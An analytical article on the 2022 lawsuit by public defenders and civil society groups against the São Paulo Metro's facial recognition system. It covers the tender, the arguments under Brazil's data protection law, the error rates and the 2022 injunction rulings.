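# The 2022 lawsuit against facial recognition in the São Paulo Metro

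## The camera contract and how the case reached court

In March 2022 two public defenders' offices and three civil society associations sued the Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo (the Metrô), the state-controlled company that runs most of the city's metro, to stop it from using facial recognition on passengers. A judge blocked use of the system that month, and an appeal court lifted the block on 10 October 2022. In *Os riscos do reconhecimento facial para a persecução penal*, a University of Brasília law monograph that draws on the court file, Mendonça (2024) found that the case was still waiting for a court-ordered expert examination.

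### Public civil actions and the data protection law

The claimants filed a public civil action, a lawsuit in which a public body or an association defends a right that belongs to a whole group. Law 7,347/1985 allows the Public Prosecutor's Office, public defenders' offices, governments and their agencies to file one, along with associations that have normally existed for at least a year and whose purposes cover the interest at stake. No passenger had to join the suit or show a personal injury, because the claimants acted on behalf of everyone who uses the stations. If a court awards collective moral damages in such a suit, which compensate harm to a whole community, the money usually goes to a fund or to projects rather than to individuals.

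Much of the argument depended on the General Data Protection Law (LGPD, Law 13,709/2018). The LGPD classes biometric data as sensitive when they relate to a particular person, and whoever handles such data needs that person's specific consent or another of the grounds in article 11. Article 4, III, exempts data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation from most of the law. As a condition of this exemption, a separate statute is supposed to govern the exempt processing, keep it proportionate and respect the LGPD's general principles. Congress had not passed such a statute when Mendonça wrote, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from its absence.

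### What the Metrô bought

On 2 July 2019 the Metrô announced an international tender, LPI 10014557, for stage 3 of its electronic monitoring system (SME-3) on Lines 1-Blue, 2-Green and 3-Red. Its existing cameras were a mix of analogue and digital, and only some were connected to its control centres. Two consortia bid, and Engie Ineo Johnson won amid administrative and court disputes over alleged favouritism. Mendonça puts the total contract price at R$58,618,282.54, while the claimants used R$42,798,438.63, which excludes taxes. The consortium was to supply about 5,000 cameras, about 600 of which would feed face-matching software.

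The State Public Defenders' Office (Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo, 2022) and its co-claimants pointed out in their petition of 3 March 2022 that the clauses of the tender notice did not expressly mention face matching. The requirement was in a technical annex, which also called for SecurOS software, storage of the images, the capacity to load data from inside and outside the company, and possible links to other monitoring systems. The Metrô maintained that the purposes had been clear since the notice came out.

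Installation started on Line 3. The claimants used press reports to count 91 facial recognition cameras by July 2021: 37 at Carrão station, 29 at Guilhermina-Esperança and 25 at Belém. The state governor formally opened the system on that line on 21 November 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil deploys ISS facial recognition to secure São Paulo metro*.

### From camera to alert

The petition describes how face matching works in general, and Mendonça's account of the Metrô's defence shows where the parts sit. Put together, the chain runs like this:

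1. A camera films everyone in view and sends the video to the Metrô's operational control centre.
2. At the centre, SecurOS FaceX, the video and face-matching software from the company ISS (Intelligent Security Systems), locates the faces, filters out poor images and adjusts each face to a frontal view at a standard scale.
3. The software measures features such as the distances between eyes, nose and chin and turns them into numbers. LAPIN, a Brazilian research laboratory on internet policy, calls the result a face template, or facial signature.
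4. The software compares the template with those of the people on a list and calculates a distance for each pair. A short distance means a close likeness, and the output is a ranking with the nearest face first.
5. If a face on the list is close enough, an operator receives an alert. Somebody has to decide how close is enough. A loose setting produces more false positives, in which the software matches a passenger to a different person on the list, while a strict one misses more of the people it is looking for.
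6. The Metrô keeps the images on its internal network for 30 days, after which new recordings overwrite them.

Security Magazine's *São Paulo Metro system deploys facial recognition in transit stations* describes about 1,400 cameras on Line 3, in 18 stations and two rail yards, and a control centre that alerts operators to suspicious activity in real time.

The Metrô's account changed most on the list of faces against which passengers would be compared. In October 2019 the company told Idec, the consumer institute that later joined the suit, that matching would happen in real time and would at first use only "the Metrô's database". Using anything wider would depend on agreements with public security bodies, which hold pictures of wanted and missing people. In court the company later denied that its main aim was to compare passengers' faces with a database of its own. By April 2022 it was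 arguing that SME-3 would have no bank of images of specific people, only footage from the stations. In its defence to the lawsuit, it added that comparing a face in the 30-day store with an outside database would require an agreement with the police or a similar body. Under that account, the software might search recorded footage for a face on another organisation's list, rather than check every passenger live against the Metrô's own.

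The claimants described the project as facial recognition of all passengers because, even if the list holds only fugitives and missing children, the software cannot find them without first measuring the faces of the people around them.

The Metrô described the same purchase as a modernisation of its surveillance cameras. According to an order of 12 April 2022 by the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022), the state appeal court, the Metrô argued that identifying faces was a small function of the software, for specific cases such as a missing person, someone who had committed a crime on the premises, or a court order. The rest of the system would spot abandoned objects, people on the tracks and possible suicide attempts, and would help staff decide when to add trains or slow the escalators. None of those tasks requires identifying anyone. The figure of 600 cameras in 5,000 partly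 supports this description, but it is a poor guide to the share of passengers filmed, since a few cameras at a station's turnstiles would film nearly everyone who enters.

### The 2020 action for documents

The claimants spent more than two years trying to learn these things before they sued. Idec wrote to the Metrô on 27 September 2019 and received a reply on 11 October. The company gave the 30-day storage period and justified the technology by citing its commitment to safety and innovation. It answered the question about passengers' consent by saying only that the design complied with all applicable legislation, including the LGPD.

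In 2020 the same five organisations went to court for the documents (case 1006616-14.2020.8.26.0053). Brazilian procedure allows a stand-alone action to produce evidence where knowing the facts might justify a later lawsuit or make one unnecessary. The judge does not decide who is right, and the other side cannot contest the claim in the usual way. The claimants made eleven requests, which covered:

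- proof that the system was reliable;
- an analysis of its impact on data protection;
- the origin and contents of any existing database, and who would have access to it;
- the way the Metrô would obtain parents' consent for children's data;
- plans for anonymising, storing, governing and sharing the data;
- an estimate of the cost of failures and leaks, with the minutes approving it and the impact analysis;
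- the formal reasons for the tender;
- a budget to cover damage from leaks over the next 20 years.

On 12 February 2020 Judge Renata Barros Souto Maior Baião granted everything except the 20-year budget and gave the Metrô 30 working days.

The Metrô responded mostly with tender paperwork. It produced the bidders' certificates of technical capacity, the security specifications, the technical description of the system and its own information-security guidelines. The certificates show that a company was fit to bid but do not measure how often the software misidentifies people. According to the petition of the Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo and its co-claimants, the Metrô supplied no document about the database and no assessment of the risks to passengers. Computer scientists coordinated by Roberto Hirata Jr. of the University of São Paulo reviewed the papers for the claimants. They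 found nothing on how the Metrô would balance false positives against missed matches or on which faces the developers had used to train the software.

The Metrô had not written an impact report, a document in which whoever controls the data describes the processing, its risks and the safeguards. But the LGPD, which provides for these reports, was not yet in force when the judge made her order. In the claimants' view, lawmakers had delayed the law precisely so that companies could adapt to it. The Metrô wrote an impact report later, during the 2022 lawsuit.

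The Metrô's written answers helped the claimants more than its documents did. The company stated that its handling of passengers' data, including children's, would "certainly" not rest on consent, because the LGPD offers other legal grounds. It had no formal plan to share the database, though it noted that the law would let it do so by agreement. In a second filing, it instead denied that SME-3 would collect or store passengers' personal data at all. It also pointed to the signs in stations that tell people they are on camera. Then in June 2021, the state's transport secretary, Alexandre Baldy, told a news agency that the cameras would recognise people on police wanted lists, although he denied that anyone wanted to watch citizens. The claimants cited these statements together in their petition as evidence that the Metrô had been evasive. A more charitable reading is that the company had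 bought the capability before deciding how to use it. That would explain the shifting answers, but it would not help the Metrô much, since the LGPD requires a specific purpose for processing data.

The judge formally accepted the material, and the evidence action ended without a winner. The claimants built their next case on the file from that action.

### Who sued

Five organisations signed the petition in case 1010667-97.2022.8.26.0053. The State Public Defenders' Office, which provides legal help to people who cannot afford it, acted through its units for consumers, human rights, racial equality and diversity, and children. The Federal Public Defenders' Office, its national counterpart, acted through its regional human rights office in São Paulo. Idec (Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor) is a consumer association founded in 1987 that regularly brings collective suits. Intervozes,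 founded in 2003, campaigns for communication as a human right. Artigo 19 Brasil is part of an international organisation, founded in London in 1987, that promotes free expression and access to information. Artigo 19 Brasil's coordinator, Sheila de Carvalho, said in Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) that the case could affect how courts nationwide apply the LGPD.

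Some accounts add a sixth claimant. Intervozes' announcement, *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies*, lists the Coletivo de Advocacia em Direitos Humanos (CADHu), a collective of human rights lawyers, among the parties. But the petition names only five claimants, both in its opening and in the passage that introduces their requests. CADHu appears on the signature pages, where Eloísa Machado de Almeida signs as lawyer "of CADHu and Intervozes", so the collective supplied counsel but was not a claimant.

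### The earlier case against ViaQuatro

Idec had already won a case against a different company, ViaQuatro, the private operator of the São Paulo metro's Line 4-Yellow. ViaQuatro had installed advertising screens in seven stations, with cameras that estimated the age group, gender and emotions of people who looked at the advertisements. Idec sued in 2018, and the State Public Defenders' Office later joined as co-claimant. ViaQuatro replied that its equipment only detected faces to compile statistics and never identified anyone.

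On 7 May 2021, Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of the 37th Civil Court, a first-instance court, ruled against ViaQuatro (State of São Paulo Court of Appeals, 2021). She held that the company had failed to prove its claim about statistics. In her view, even detecting faces without identifying people seemed to involve biometric data. She barred ViaQuatro from collecting images without passengers' prior consent and awarded R$100,000 in collective moral damages, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. On 10 May 2023, the appeal court raised the sum to R$500,000, payable to a public fund, and Idec (2023) noted that ViaQuatro could still appeal.

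The judgment was of limited use against the Metrô. Judge Conceição contrasted the advertising screens with security cameras that protect passengers or help enforce the law, which she thought "would not only be acceptable, but necessary". She was not ruling on face matching for security, so the remark does not settle that question, but it tends to support the Metrô's position. Unlike ViaQuatro, a private company measuring reactions to advertisements, the Metrô is a state company that invoked public security, so it could try to rely on the exemption.

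Press reports have not clearly distinguished the two cases. Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in São Paulo metro* covers the 2022 injunction against the Metrô, then adds that a court had ordered ViaQuatro the year before to halt "the facial recognition system" in the metro, as if the metro had only one. In the Intervozes announcement, De Carvalho describes the 2022 suit as the first to challenge facial recognition in publicly accessible places, which is true only if the advertising screens do not count as facial recognition.

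### State bill 865/2019

While the Metrô was carrying out its contract, the state assembly was separately considering a bill on facial recognition. State deputy Rodrigo Gambale had proposed bill 865/2019 to require the cameras in every station and carriage of the Metrô and of CPTM, the state's commuter railway. The assembly's constitution and justice committee objected that only the executive could direct the state administration in this way. Deputies then passed a version that authorised the cameras but did not require them. LAPIN dates the vote to 10 February 2021, while the petition gives 16 February.

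LAPIN, together with the digital rights group Access Now, the Rio research institute ITS Rio and other organisations, called for a full veto of the bill. They objected that it contained no safeguards for passengers' data and that people with no other way to travel could not avoid the scanning. Governor João Doria vetoed it on 13 March 2021 on formal grounds, not because of any finding about privacy. The petition records no later vote to revive it.

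The veto did not affect SME-3. The tender had opened and closed before the assembly passed the bill, and the claimants stated in their petition that the two were unrelated. When they sued a year later, the Metrô had a contract for facial recognition but could not cite the bill as authority for using it.

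## What the claimants argued and how the Metrô answered

No state law authorised the cameras, so the Metrô had to find authority for face matching in more general statutes, and much of the dispute was about whether those statutes gave it. The two sides set out their cases in the petition, the Metrô's defence and the claimants' reply. Mendonça, who read all three, found that their factual claims drew mostly on the Metrô's technical description of the system and on an opinion that the research centre InternetLab wrote in answer to the claimants' questions. He does not report the opinion's conclusions.

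### Legal basis

Consent under the LGPD must be free, informed, unequivocal and tied to a stated purpose. For sensitive data, it must also be separate from other terms. People can withdraw it at any time, and the controller must prove that it obtained consent. The Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo and its co-claimants treated the Metrô's earlier statement that it would "certainly" not rely on consent as a confession. They listed and rejected all the law's other grounds, including research, health care and fraud prevention, but gave reasons for only two. They argued that no law obliges a metro to collect facial data, and that transport policy does not depend on biometric data in the way that an income-support programme depends on its applicants' details.

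The Metrô replied that consent was only one of several grounds for handling data. Instituto Alana (2022), a children's rights organisation that asked to join the case as *amicus curiae* (an outside body offering the court its expertise), reported in its filing that the Metrô relied on article 11, II, of the LGPD, which lists the grounds for handling sensitive data without consent. The company also invoked the public-security exemption in article 4, III. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo's *Agravo de Instrumento nº 2079077-58.2022.8.26.0000* (2022), the appeal order of 12 April, records that the Metrô also claimed to be the competent authority for public security on its own premises. It cited Law 6,149/1974, which makes a metro's operator responsible for the security of the transport.

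The claimants had already objected that the Metrô could not both comply with the LGPD and stand outside it. A defendant may plead alternatives, but the exemption has conditions of its own, and the Metrô's plans fit them poorly:

- The processing must be exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation. Finding a passenger's lost relative, one of the uses the Metrô named, is hard to fit under any of these.
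- Paragraph 1 calls for the separate statute that Congress had not passed.
- Paragraph 2 bars private-law entities from such processing unless a public-law body supervises it and the national data protection authority (ANPD) receives a specific report. The Metrô is a private-law company despite its public owner. Neither the appeal order nor Mendonça's account of the defence mentions a supervising body or a report to the ANPD.
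- Paragraph 4 stops private-law entities from processing the whole of a security database unless their capital is entirely public. The claimants called the Metrô an *empresa pública*, a type of company with wholly public capital. If that label is right, the company passes this test but still has to meet paragraph 2.

The claimants also denied that the Metrô was a security authority. Article 144 of the Constitution gives public security to the police forces and fire brigades, while the company's articles of association cover transport, property and advertising. The claimants argued that working with the police does not turn a transport company into a police body. Mendonça adds that the Supreme Court treats the constitutional list as closed and once refused to let a state add its traffic department. He also cites Milanez, who takes the contrary view that the missing statute amounts to tacit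 permission. Mendonça's reading is more convincing, because an exemption from one law does not confer a power, and public bodies in Brazil may do only what the law authorises.

That leaves Law 6,149/1974 as the Metrô's best source of authority. A duty to keep the metro secure clearly supports guards and ordinary cameras, but the Metrô did not explain why it should also cover measuring passengers' faces. The claimants' petition did not mention the 1974 law, and it quoted only paragraph 1 of article 4, although paragraph 2 would have helped them more.

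### Purpose and transparency

A data controller must have a specific and explicit purpose, tell people what that purpose is, and use no more data than it requires. The claimants argued that the reasons the Metrô gave Idec in 2019, such as better image storage and automatic alarms, did not require facial recognition.

They also contrasted SME-3 with verification, in which the software compares two images, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against the passport photo. SME-3 would check faces against a list, and the people on camera would not have presented themselves for a check.

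The Metrô insisted that this was a minor function, but it described its limits in different ways. On appeal it listed missing people, crimes on its premises and court orders. According to Instituto Alana, the Metrô named only two triggers in its defence: an agreement with a public security body, or a passenger's request for help finding a lost relative. An agreement with the police might cover the cases it listed on appeal. The claimants complained that the Metrô had not guaranteed that it would keep to the uses it declared.

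The company also called the use of other bodies' databases "mere conjecture" and gave this as a reason to let the project continue. This undercut its own legal argument, because its public-security purpose depended largely on working with the police, and much of that purpose would also be conjecture if the agreement was.

The claimants feared that the system could be used to track passengers, not only to search for fugitives. The University of São Paulo scientists warned in their report that anyone with access to the system and pictures of a person could find that person's appearances over the previous 30 days and work out their routes, times and routines. Data from the Bilhete Único, the city's transport card, would make this easier, since buyers register with their taxpayer number. The Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo and its co-claimants added that the Metrô's information-security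 guidelines called personal data company "assets" and did not mention the LGPD.

The Metrô answered that a face with no name or taxpayer number attached is not personal data, and that it would encrypt the images. The claimants had the stronger argument, because the LGPD protects people who are identifiable as well as those already identified. Encrypted images are not anonymous, since anyone with the key can decrypt them.

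The claimants' argument about "all passengers" is weaker because it assumes live matching. A search of stored footage would measure only the faces of people in the chosen recordings, and the claimants did not address that narrower use separately in their petition.

### The impact report

The Metrô told the court before the injunction that it had prepared an impact report, and it attached the document to its defence. The judge sealed the report at the company's request, so only the parties could read it. The Metrô said the report classified the risks, proposed ways to reduce harm if something failed, and matched each purpose to a legal basis.

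According to Mendonça, the claimants made three objections in their reply:

1. The report came too late. The Metrô had written it for the lawsuit, when it should have done so before the tender, to help it decide whether the purchase was necessary and proportionate.
2. It did not correctly describe what the Metrô would do with the data.
3. It left out the main risks to passengers, and so offered no effective measures against them.

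The first objection is stronger in principle than in law. By the claimants' own account, the Metrô signed the contract before the LGPD took effect, so it is hard to say that the law required an impact report before the tender. It is harder to excuse the Metrô for still having no report to show by July 2021, when the law was in force and some of the cameras were already in stations. The public-security exemption does not entirely remove the issue, because article 4 requires the ANPD to request impact reports for exempt processing too.

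Under their third objection, the claimants argued that the Metrô, which had admitted that false positives would occur, had not assessed what would happen if the system misidentified black passengers, street vendors, people begging or trans people. They said it had also not considered whether a false alert might lead to violence by metro security staff, who they said had a history of it. Other risks they listed as missing included the surveillance of social movements, the scanning of children without parental consent, and employees using the system to follow particular passengers, which they said had happened at other operators.

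Mendonça concludes that an earlier and fuller report would probably have led the Metrô not to buy the technology. This is speculation, because he could not see the document and an impact report does not bind the company that writes it. Because the report is sealed, outsiders also cannot check the second and third objections. The seal may protect security details, but it kept passengers from reading the one document meant to explain the risks to them.

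### Errors and discrimination

The claimants argued that every face-matching system makes mistakes, and that these mistakes are serious at the Metrô's scale of about 4 million passengers a day. The Metrô answered with a report, provided by its supplier, ISS, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-matching algorithms. The software uses an algorithm from the Russian developer Tevian. On passport-type photos, the test found a false positive rate of about 0.1% and an average false negative rate, where the software misses a true match, of 0.91%. The Metrô called these rates low and promised further tests in the stations after installation.

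Even with a low error rate, most alerts can be false. Suppose the software checks each of 4 million passengers once a day, 100 of whom are on the list, and does as well on moving crowds as on passport photos. It would find about 99 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the others, or about 4,000 people. Only 2.4% of the roughly 4,100 alerts would be right.

This assumes that 0.1% is the chance of a false alert each time the software searches the whole list. Mendonça does not specify this, and the figure could instead be the chance of error each time the software compares two faces. Each name on the list would then add another chance of a false match for the same passenger. With *N* names and independent errors, the probability of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.999^*N*.

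| What the 0.1% measures | Passengers wrongly flagged per day | Share of flagged passengers who are on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Each search of the whole list | about 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Each comparison, 100 names on the list | about 381,000 | 0.026% |
| Each comparison, 1,000 names on the list | about 2.5 million | 0.004% |

The last two results would be unworkable for any operator, so the Metrô would have to choose a stricter setting and accept more missed matches. Because it had not disclosed its setting, the NIST figures cannot be used to predict how the system would perform in the stations.

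The number of false matches also depends on what the system is used for, which the parties disputed. If staff searched for one lost child among 5,000 faces recorded at a single station, an error rate of 0.1% per comparison would produce about five false matches, which a person could check in minutes. The Metrô's accuracy figures therefore support the narrow use it described in court much better than live checks against a wanted list.

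On discrimination, the claimants described two problems. First, the software may make more mistakes with some faces because developers trained it on too few similar ones. The University of São Paulo scientists noted that such systems typically produce more false positives for people with dark skin and found no sign that the Metrô had tried to correct for this. Second, if the list draws on police records that already contain a disproportionate number of black people, even accurate software will direct more attention at them. The claimants cited a survey by public defenders which found that 83% of people wrongly jailed in Brazil after photo identification were black. The survey shows who suffers from misidentification, but because those errors came from people looking at photographs, it doesn't show how often SecurOS FaceX would misidentify someone.

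The claimants' evidence on trans passengers was weaker. They cited a 2019 University of Colorado study that tested whether software labelled a person's gender correctly, which is a different task from matching a face to a list. Accuracy was 98.3% for cisgender women and 97.6% for cisgender men, against 87.3% for trans women and 70.5% for trans men.

The Metrô reported that error rates varied only slightly with age and sex. Mendonça's account of its defence gives no breakdown by race, which was the claimants' main concern. The claimants had no measurements of this software on Brazilian faces. Mendonça notes that neither side discussed whether police or prosecutors could use a match as evidence, though that is where a wrong match could do the most harm.

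### Children, consumers and public assembly

The LGPD requires anyone handling children's data to act in the children's best interest and, in general, to obtain specific consent from a parent or guardian. The claimants argued that the Metrô could not do this for every child who passes a camera. According to Instituto Alana's summary, the company replied that the grounds in article 11, II, applied to children and adults alike. This reply does not explain how the company would meet the separate rule for children.

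The most sympathetic use the Metrô cited was searching for missing children. The claimants answered that children's faces change quickly, so the software does worst with the children it is supposed to help, and that a mistaken stop by security staff could traumatise a child. The argument about ageing is strong for a child who disappeared years ago, but it hardly applies to one who got lost that afternoon and whose parent has a recent photo. The claimants did not separate the two cases.

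The Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo and its co-claimants also relied on consumer law, comparing the arrangement to a standard-form contract that passengers cannot negotiate. Many passengers have no other way to reach work, school or a hospital. The claimants argued that making them give up biometric data for an unclear purpose was an abusive practice that took excessive advantage of them. The argument about dependence is sound, but parts of the consumer-law chapter fit the case badly. The claimants refer there to the collection of passengers' emotions, which was the complaint against ViaQuatro, and cite a ban on discriminatory advertising.

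On freedom of assembly, they argued that people travel to protests by metro and may stay away if they fear being traced. They cited a United Nations rapporteur's call to prohibit the indiscriminate surveillance of people exercising this right. They also wrote that India had arrested 1,100 peaceful protesters after identifying them by face recognition, but the headline they cited refers to 1,100 people *identified* in an inquiry into riots.

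According to Instituto Alana, the Metrô defended its compliance on all these points only in general terms. The claimants did not show that the Metrô had ever monitored a protest, so their argument was about what the system made possible.

### What the claimants asked for

The claimants mainly asked the court to permanently ban the Metrô from using any system that captures biometric data for facial recognition in its stations, trains and adjoining areas. The ban would not be limited to SME-3, so the company could not avoid it by buying different software.

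If the court allowed some facial recognition, the claimants wanted it to impose five conditions together:

- each passenger's written consent, which the passenger could withdraw free of charge;
- a protocol for the software's sensitivity, evidence that it was not biased, and an impact assessment before any capture began;
- no sharing of the Metrô's database and no use of anyone else's;
- no capture of children's biometric data or, failing that, parental consent;
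- continued access to the metro for anyone who refused.

In practice, this fallback would have nearly the same effect as the ban. The software must measure a person's face before it can check whether that person has consented, and the third condition would rule out police lists of wanted people.

The claimants also sought collective moral damages of "not less than" R$42,798,438.63, according to the petition's closing requests. The opening summary gives R$42,279,438.63, which is evidently a slip. The higher figure also appears in the claimants' explanation of the sum and in the formal value of the case, and it matches the contract price they quote elsewhere.

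To set the amount they sought, the claimants first considered R$1,000 for each of 4 million daily passengers. That came to R$4 billion, more than they thought the Metrô could pay, so they used the price of the SME-3 contract instead. The money would go to projects that protect the data of people who use public services. The figure is an arbitrary measure of harm, because most of the cameras in the contract would not feed the face-matching software.

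The claim also depends on whether the Metrô had processed passengers' faces, which was disputed. The claimants sought compensation for processing that they said had already taken place, and wrote that "potentially" millions of passengers were affected. According to the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, the Metrô maintained that the system was not yet operational. Brazilian case law does not require proof of suffering for collective moral damages, but the claimants still had to show that the processing had occurred. Their count of installed cameras did not establish that the matching software had been running.

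## The rulings from March 2022 onwards

The claimants asked for an injunction, an urgent provisional order, at the start of the case because a final judgment could take years. The courts made four decisions in 2022, three on the injunction and one on outside organisations and evidence. They did not rule in any of these on whether facial recognition in the stations is lawful.

### 22 March 2022: the injunction

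The request went to Judge Cynthia Thomé of the 6th Public Treasury Court, a first-instance court that hears cases involving public bodies. The claimants wanted her to order the Metrô to do three things, each on pain of a daily fine:

1. stop capturing and processing biometric data for facial recognition under SME-3;
2. stop installing new equipment for that purpose;
3. adopt no facial recognition system for passengers until the case was over and no appeal remained.

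Judge Thomé granted the request in part (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022). She barred the Metrô from running a system that captures and processes passengers' biometric data for facial recognition. She refused the second request, allowing installation to continue, and set no fine. Her wording is close to that of the third request and does not mention SME-3, so the Metrô probably could not have avoided the ban by changing software.

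Brazilian procedure allows an urgent order when the claimant's right looks probable and waiting could cause harm. On the first condition, Judge Thomé relied almost entirely on what the Metrô had failed to explain. Nobody disputed that the system included facial recognition, but she found that the tender documents, the contract and the answers to bidders' questions did not state the criteria, conditions or purposes for using it. In her view, the Metrô's response to the injunction request still did not give precise information about how it would store the data or use the function.

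In that response, the Metrô invoked the public-security exemption for most of the processing. The judge replied that "nothing is formalised" and that using the system to serve public bodies was still "mere conjecture". She took this as a sign that the project itself was unsafe. She was objecting to the state of the Metrô's plans and did not rule on whether the exemption could cover a metro company. She summarised the claimants' arguments about consent, children and racial discrimination without deciding any of them.

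On the risk of harm, she wrote that the case raised technical questions that would need evidence, but that the system could affect citizens' fundamental rights in the meantime. She weighed this against the Metrô's large investment and the contract in force, and thought that stopping installation could cause irreversible losses.

Her compromise barred the Metrô from using the software to measure faces. The company could still film passengers and, on the wording of the order, use functions that need no biometric data, such as spotting abandoned objects. The drawback for the claimants was that the company could finish building the system while the case continued, then switch on face matching soon after any reversal.

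### Errors in press coverage

Several reports described a broader ruling than Judge Thomé's. In its article on the system's opening that November, Biometric Update wrote that a court had called for a stop to the "implementation" of SecurOS FaceX because it violated citizens' right to privacy. Both claims are wrong, since installation continued and the judge found a potential threat to fundamental rights, not a violation.

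The second error, treating the claimants' argument as the judge's finding, probably comes from the way Brazilian judges write. Judge Thomé began by summarising the petition, including its claim that the measure was illegal and disproportionate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, filed a Biometric Update report under a title that gives "Illegal and Disproportionate Violation" of privacy as the reason for the suspension.

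Judge Thomé wrote that facial recognition was still being implemented and was not yet running, so on her account the injunction prevented future use rather than stopping existing use. She did not investigate the point, but the Metrô also said so on appeal. Global Voices, however, reported that the system had been "in use since early 2020" and that the court had ordered the Metrô to stop using it. Early 2020 is when the Metrô announced the project, as the same article mentions. The headline of Biometric Update's March report also implies that the system was already running, since it refers to a suspension of facial recognition "use".

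The order at the end of the decision contains no daily fine. The opening mentions fines because the judge copied the claimants' requests there, which may confuse readers. Judges can add a fine later if a party disobeys, so the injunction was still binding, but the Metrô did not face an automatic penalty for each day of a breach.

### 12 April 2022: the appeal court keeps the injunction in place

The Metrô told reporters that it would appeal and prove that it complied with data protection law. It filed an interlocutory appeal, which challenges a provisional order while the main case continues, and asked the court to suspend the injunction until the appeal was decided. The request went to Judge Maria Laura Tavares of the 5th Public Law Chamber, the rapporteur, who handles an appeal before the full panel votes.

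Besides defending the project on the merits, the Metrô attacked the claim of urgency. Its arguments, as the appeal order of the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022) records them, were these:

- The claimants had sued only after the tender, the signing of the contract and the start of the work, which suggested that there was no danger in letting the contract run.
- Almost two years had passed between the action for documents and the lawsuit. People facing an urgent threat do not wait that long, especially when the system is not yet operational.
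- Courts presume that administrative acts are lawful, and the claimants had not overturned that presumption.
- The greater risk of harm ran the other way. The contract would improve an essential public service, and suspending it could cause the Metrô irreversible losses.

The Metrô's own account weakens the argument about delay. Waiting counts heavily against claimants who have watched the harm happen, but the Metrô said that it had not been using facial recognition. The claimants had also spent part of the two years trying to find out what the company had bought. The Metrô's argument that the system was not operational was stronger, because it is hard to show that harm is imminent when nobody has announced a starting date.

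Judge Tavares reasoned that the ban on running the system caused the Metrô no loss because the system was not running. The Metrô's warning about a suspended contract did not help its case, since Judge Thomé had expressly allowed installation to continue. Judge Tavares therefore saw no reason to grant the company's request before hearing from the claimants.

She refused the suspension "for now", after what she called a cursory analysis that did not address the merits. She had not considered the Metrô's claim that its monitoring "rigorously obeys" the LGPD, although Global Voices presented her decision as a rejection of it. She gave the claimants 15 days to respond and then sent the case to the state's chief prosecutor's office for an opinion. Until the panel voted, the Metrô could keep installing cameras and software but could not use them to recognise faces.

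On appeal, the Metrô used Judge Thomé's own phrase, "mere conjecture", to argue that the project should continue. She had treated uncertainty about the system as a reason to hold it back, but the Metrô took it to mean that the claimants had not proved any danger.

### 29 July 2022: outside experts and evidence

While the appeal was pending, four organisations asked to join the main case as *amici curiae*. Instituto Alana (2022), the children's rights organisation, applied on 8 June. LAPIN applied separately. Two groups from Recife applied together: IP.rec, a research institute on law and technology, and the Centro Popular de Direitos Humanos (CPDH), a human rights centre.

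Judge Thomé refused to admit any of the organisations as *amicus*. In her decision of 29 July (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022), she accepted that the matter was extremely relevant, the subject specialised and the social effects wide, which are the Code of Civil Procedure's criteria for admitting an *amicus*. But she thought that the claimants' side, with two public defenders' offices and three associations, already represented a broad range of interests, and that more participants would slow the case down. She added that the organisations were free to give the claimants technical information outside the proceedings.

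The first reason has some force. The signatories included the State Public Defenders' Office's unit for children, for example, so Instituto Alana was not the only body speaking for children. The second is less convincing, because she treated the applicants as if they would become extra claimants. An *amicus* does not become a party, and the judge decides what it may do, so she could have limited each organisation to a single written submission. Her alternative also meant that any information the organisations passed to the claimants would reach her as one side's evidence, in a case she had described in March as extremely complex and technical.

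In the same decision she told both sides to say what evidence they wanted to produce and why. This routine step led to the expert examination, which was still pending two years later.

### 10 October 2022: the appeal court lifts the injunction

The 5th Public Law Chamber allowed the Metrô's appeal on 10 October 2022 and overturned the injunction. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa*, by the data protection lawyers Palhares and Villela (2023), quotes the chamber's reasons. The chamber found neither urgency nor a risk of serious harm that would be difficult to repair, both of which are required for an injunction. It described the claimants' account of the risks to individuals and society as "premature and inconclusive".

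The chamber thus counted the uncertainty against the claimants, as is usual with urgent orders, since the party requesting one has to show the danger. This requirement was harder for these claimants to meet than for most, because much of what they could not prove concerned matters that the Metrô controlled and had not disclosed in the 2020 action, such as the list of faces the software would search for.

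The state governor opened the system on Line 3 six weeks after the judgment. This weakened the chamber's reasoning if by "premature" it meant that the system was too far from operation to justify an urgent order. If it meant that nobody had yet tested the alleged risks, the opening made no difference, because the expert examination had not taken place.

Palhares and Villela write that the court "authorised" the Metrô to install and operate facial recognition, which overstates the ruling. The chamber removed a prohibition, but gave the company no permission it had lacked before the lawsuit, and installation had never stopped. In the reasons that Palhares and Villela quote, the chamber did not find that the Metrô had a legal basis for processing passengers' faces, that the public-security exemption applied or that the software was accurate enough.

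From 10 October the Metrô could switch on face matching without breaching any order in this case, though it remained subject to the LGPD and other laws. The claimants kept their request for a permanent ban. They could also ask Judge Thomé for a new injunction if they had new facts, such as proof that the Metrô was checking passengers against a police list, because provisional orders can change as a case develops. Mendonça's account of the injunction ends with the October judgment and mentions no further appeal.

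### The system since October 2022

At the Line 3 opening in November 2022, Governor Rodrigo Garcia said the Metrô would use the system for security and to find missing people. According to Biometric Update, 945 of the line's cameras were new and 436 were digital cameras the Metrô already had. Garcia said cameras with SecurOS FaceX would follow on Lines 1 and 2 within 18 months, or by about May 2024.

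The clearest statement that the Metrô had put facial recognition into service comes from the company that sold it. In a press release of 8 December 2022, ISS (2022) announced that the Metrô had "deployed" SecurOS FaceX on Line 3 and that the governor had "implemented" it at the control centre the month before. ISS also claimed that the wider system had more facial recognition licences than any other in the Americas, but a customer can hold a licence without using the function. ISS did not say whose faces the software was looking for, how many alerts it had produced or whether it was checking passengers live.

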